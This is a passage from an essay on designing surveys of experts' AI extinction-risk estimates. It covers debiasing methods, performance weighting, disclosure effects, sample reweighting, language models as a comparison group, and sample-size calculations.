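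Two researchers who accept both of those figures can still give very different totals because they disagree about the pace of progress. If we ignore the moderate scenario, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance arrives at 2.8%, and someone who gives it an 80% chance arrives at 8.4%. Separating pace from danger is useful because developers and safety researchers both gain if people expect rapid progress, but they have opposite interests in how dangerous people think it is.

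### Considering the opposite

Asking people to be fair doesn't seem to make them fairer. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Those told to be as objective as possible still rated the studies in line with their views. The bias disappeared among those told to ask themselves whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

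In the lawsuit experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein describe, warning students about self-serving bias didn't bring the two sides' predictions closer, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions fell from about $22,000 to about $5,000, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

An AI researcher could do the same before giving an estimate. A developer would list the best reasons to think the company's safety tests miss something, and a safety researcher would list the best reasons to think ordinary engineering will be enough to manage the risk. The exercise would probably help less with people who have argued about the subject for years and already know the other side's case. In 2023, eight weeks of structured argument barely changed the estimates of the sceptics and worried experts.

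Experts can also overlook influences outside their subject. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining the judgments of technical experts with those of people who understand policy, economics and the adoption of technology, and repeating the exchange several times. In the pilot study, forecasters who read briefing material on those wider influences gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Technology forecasts often have ranges that are too narrow, so wider ones can be an improvement, but width alone doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

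For AI, this approach would have machine learning researchers estimate what a system could do and specialists in regulation or military procurement estimate how people would respond. Developers would no longer have to judge how prudent their own employers would be. The specialists would have their own stakes, though fewer would own shares in AI companies.

### Weighting experts by their performance

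A survey can give more weight to people who judge well, rather than trying to make each person less biased. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a range, with a 5% chance that the truth is below it and a 5% chance that it is above, and a middle value that the truth is as likely to be above as below. The organisers then weight each expert by how well calibrated they are and how narrow their ranges are.

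On 20 test questions, about two of the true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

| True values below range, in lower half, in upper half, above range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

Performance weighting gives almost no weight to an expert whose ranges miss half the answers to test questions, however famous the expert is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared this method with a simple average in 33 professional studies. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them against the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration with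 informativeness. Much of its advantage came from narrower ranges.

Researchers' estimates of p(doom) could be weighted by their accuracy on test questions, but nobody has test questions similar enough to extinction to set those weights. Questions about benchmark scores, company revenues and safety incidents could be used instead, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

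The choice of test questions could also decide the result. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour the tournament's more worried experts, and questions about green hydrogen would favour the superforecasters. Both camps would therefore have to agree on the questions before anyone answered them. Even then, the weights would be based on how well people judge near-term events, and applying them to forecasts of extinction would assume that this skill carries over.

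### Why disclosing a stake can backfire

Another common proposal is for researchers to declare their shares and funding beside their estimates so that readers can allow for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found a problem with this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

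Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the guesser guessed high suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when they knew the guesser would be told about it. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but by less than the advisers had raised it, so disclosure made their guesses less accurate.

Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers inflated their advice partly because they expected people to discount it, and partly because warning people made exaggeration feel more acceptable. A developer who has declared a shareholding might likewise feel freer to put the risk at 1%, and a campaigner who has declared a grant might feel freer to put it at 60%. Readers would also struggle to discount these estimates correctly, since critics disagree about whether alarm raises or lowers the value of AI companies.

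Disclosure can work better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) report in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them so that they had nothing to disclose. Most AI researchers can't give up their salaries to answer a survey, but the organisers of an expert panel could recruit people who hold no shares in AI companies.

A survey team can also record respondents' stakes without publishing them by name. The team can then compare the estimates of groups with different stakes, and readers don't have to guess how much to discount each person's estimate. The team should ask about shares and funding after the risk estimate, because asking earlier could remind respondents which side they are on or make them feel free to exaggerate.

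### Separating selection from the effect of a job

If people with different beliefs choose different jobs, better question wording can't show how the jobs affected their beliefs. The direct solution is to survey people before they take a job and keep surveying them afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that this is practical over short periods by asking its panel the same question again after nine months. But its panel consists of established experts, who had already made most of their career choices when it started.

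The survey team has to decide when a career begins. A doctoral student in a safety group has already made a choice, and so has an undergraduate who attends a reading group on AI risk. Starting earlier captures more of this self-selection but wastes effort, because most undergraduates will never work in AI. People also drop out of repeated surveys. The number of experts completing the Institute's monthly surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

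Reporting results separately by stake, instead of pooling them, takes less work. A single median for "AI researchers" depends on how many company staff, academics and safety specialists happened to answer. Reporting a median for each group avoids this problem, but requires deciding who belongs in which group. A safety researcher at Anthropic may own valuable shares and also have a job that exists because of the danger, so it would be better to record each stake separately than to assign the person to one group. Useful measures include the value of shares as a multiple of annual salary, the proportion of funding from donors concerned with catastrophe, and whether the job would survive if everyone came to believe that the risk was negligible.

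Reweighting corrects a sample that contains too many people of one kind. About 28% of the respondents in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up only 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers therefore gave less weight to people with effective altruism ties and more to company staff, which barely changed the overall results.

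To restore the companies' share, each of their respondents would have to count about 2.25 times. This assumes that the staff who answered resemble those who didn't, which may not be true. Several panel members skipped questions because they had inside information, so some questions may lack answers from the people who know most about them. Reweighting also requires deciding whom the survey should represent. Published authors, people who train the largest models and everyone who works with AI are all defensible choices, and they would give different results.

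To widen recruitment, the panel's organisers also asked people to suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This makes it harder for one social circle to fill the sample, although people may choose opponents they find reasonable.

### A comparison group without careers

Language models have no salaries, shares or colleagues, so they might seem a neutral comparison group. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023. The models agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did.

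| | Median | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The models' close agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. They learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published surveys of this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk therefore thinks the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

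The models' estimates may also reflect the stakes of the companies that make them. AI companies train models to answer sensitive questions in particular ways, and a company could prefer a figure that sounds neither complacent nor hysterical. Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The expensive models may be more capable and so estimate the risk more accurately, or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk suggests training models on text without any published risk estimates, which would help to show how much the models repeat those estimates.

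A survey team could also recruit a comparison group of statisticians or engineers from other fields who don't want to work in AI. The team would pay them a fixed fee to read the same arguments from both camps and estimate the risk. They would still have prior beliefs, but their jobs and reputations wouldn't depend on their answers.

### A worked survey design

One design combines several of these methods to measure how much stakes and identity affect estimates. The survey team invites AI company staff, academics and safety researchers, all of whom agree in advance that their answers may appear under their own names. The team then randomly assigns half of each group to a named condition and half to an anonymous one. The team asks for consent before assignment because otherwise the people with the most to hide would drop out only from the named condition.

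The team also randomly assigns half the participants to answer questions about their job before giving an estimate, as in the banker experiments, while the others answer them afterwards. Everyone reports shares and funding last. The team asks everyone again every year, with an extra survey for people who change jobs.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Named and anonymous answers | Strategic reporting |
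| Job questions before and after the estimate | An effect of professional identity on what people believe or report |
| Future company staff and future safety researchers, before either take the job | Selection |
| The same person before and after changing jobs | Learning, motivated reasoning or both |

Naming respondents could make company staff report lower estimates and safety researchers report higher ones, in which case an average over the whole sample might show no effect. The team therefore has to analyse each occupation separately.

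The smaller the shift the team wants to detect, the larger the sample it needs. We measure estimates in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. On this scale, a shift of 0.5 raises an estimate of 5% to about 8%, or an estimate of 30% to about 41%. We assume that answers have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If they centred on 5%, about two-thirds of them would then fall between 0.7% and 28%.

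A standard rule for the number of people needed in each condition of a two-condition comparison is 16 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the shift. With a standard deviation of 2 and a shift of 0.5, that is 16 × 4 ÷ 0.25, or 256 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The two conditions together require 512 people from each occupation, and the same people can take part in both the anonymity test and the job reminder test. A study of three occupations therefore needs 1,536 people.

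With a response rate of 15%, the team would have to invite about 3,400 safety researchers, which may be more than the field contains. Surveying the same people twice, with the random conditions only in the second survey, would reduce the number needed in each arm from 256 to about 92 if the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. But participants might remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent.

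With the same correlation, the team could detect a shift of 0.5 by comparing about 50 people who moved into AI companies with a much larger group who stayed where they were. It should use the estimates people gave before they began looking for a new job as the baseline, since a change of mind may be the reason for the move. It should ask them again soon after they sign the contract, to help separate motivated reasoning from learning, and then after six months.

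A result of "no difference" could mean only that the study was too small. If the effect were proportional to the student auditors' bias, it would be the difference between estimates of 5% and 6.5%, or about 0.28 in log-odds. Detecting an effect that small would take about 830 people in each arm if the study had no earlier answers from them.

Answers of 0% have no log-odds, and dropping them would remove the least worried people. The team therefore has to replace them with a small probability, and the one it picks can change the results. Suppose 14% of people answer 0%, while the other answers centre on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.7 in log-odds. If the team counts 0% as 0.1%, the overall standard deviation is about 2.1 and each arm needs about 280 people. If it counts 0% as one in a million, the standard deviation rises to about 4.1 and each arm needs about 1,070.

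Before collecting data, the team should therefore announce that it will count answers below 0.1% as 0.1% and answers above 99.9% as 99.9%. It should also report the share of people who answered 0% and repeat the main comparisons with a test that uses only the order of the answers, so that the replacement value doesn't matter. The team can then ask people who answer 0% whether they mean less than one in a thousand, less than one in a million, or impossible. It should show these options only after people have given their estimates, because a list of tiny probabilities may lower the answers, as it may have done among the college graduates.
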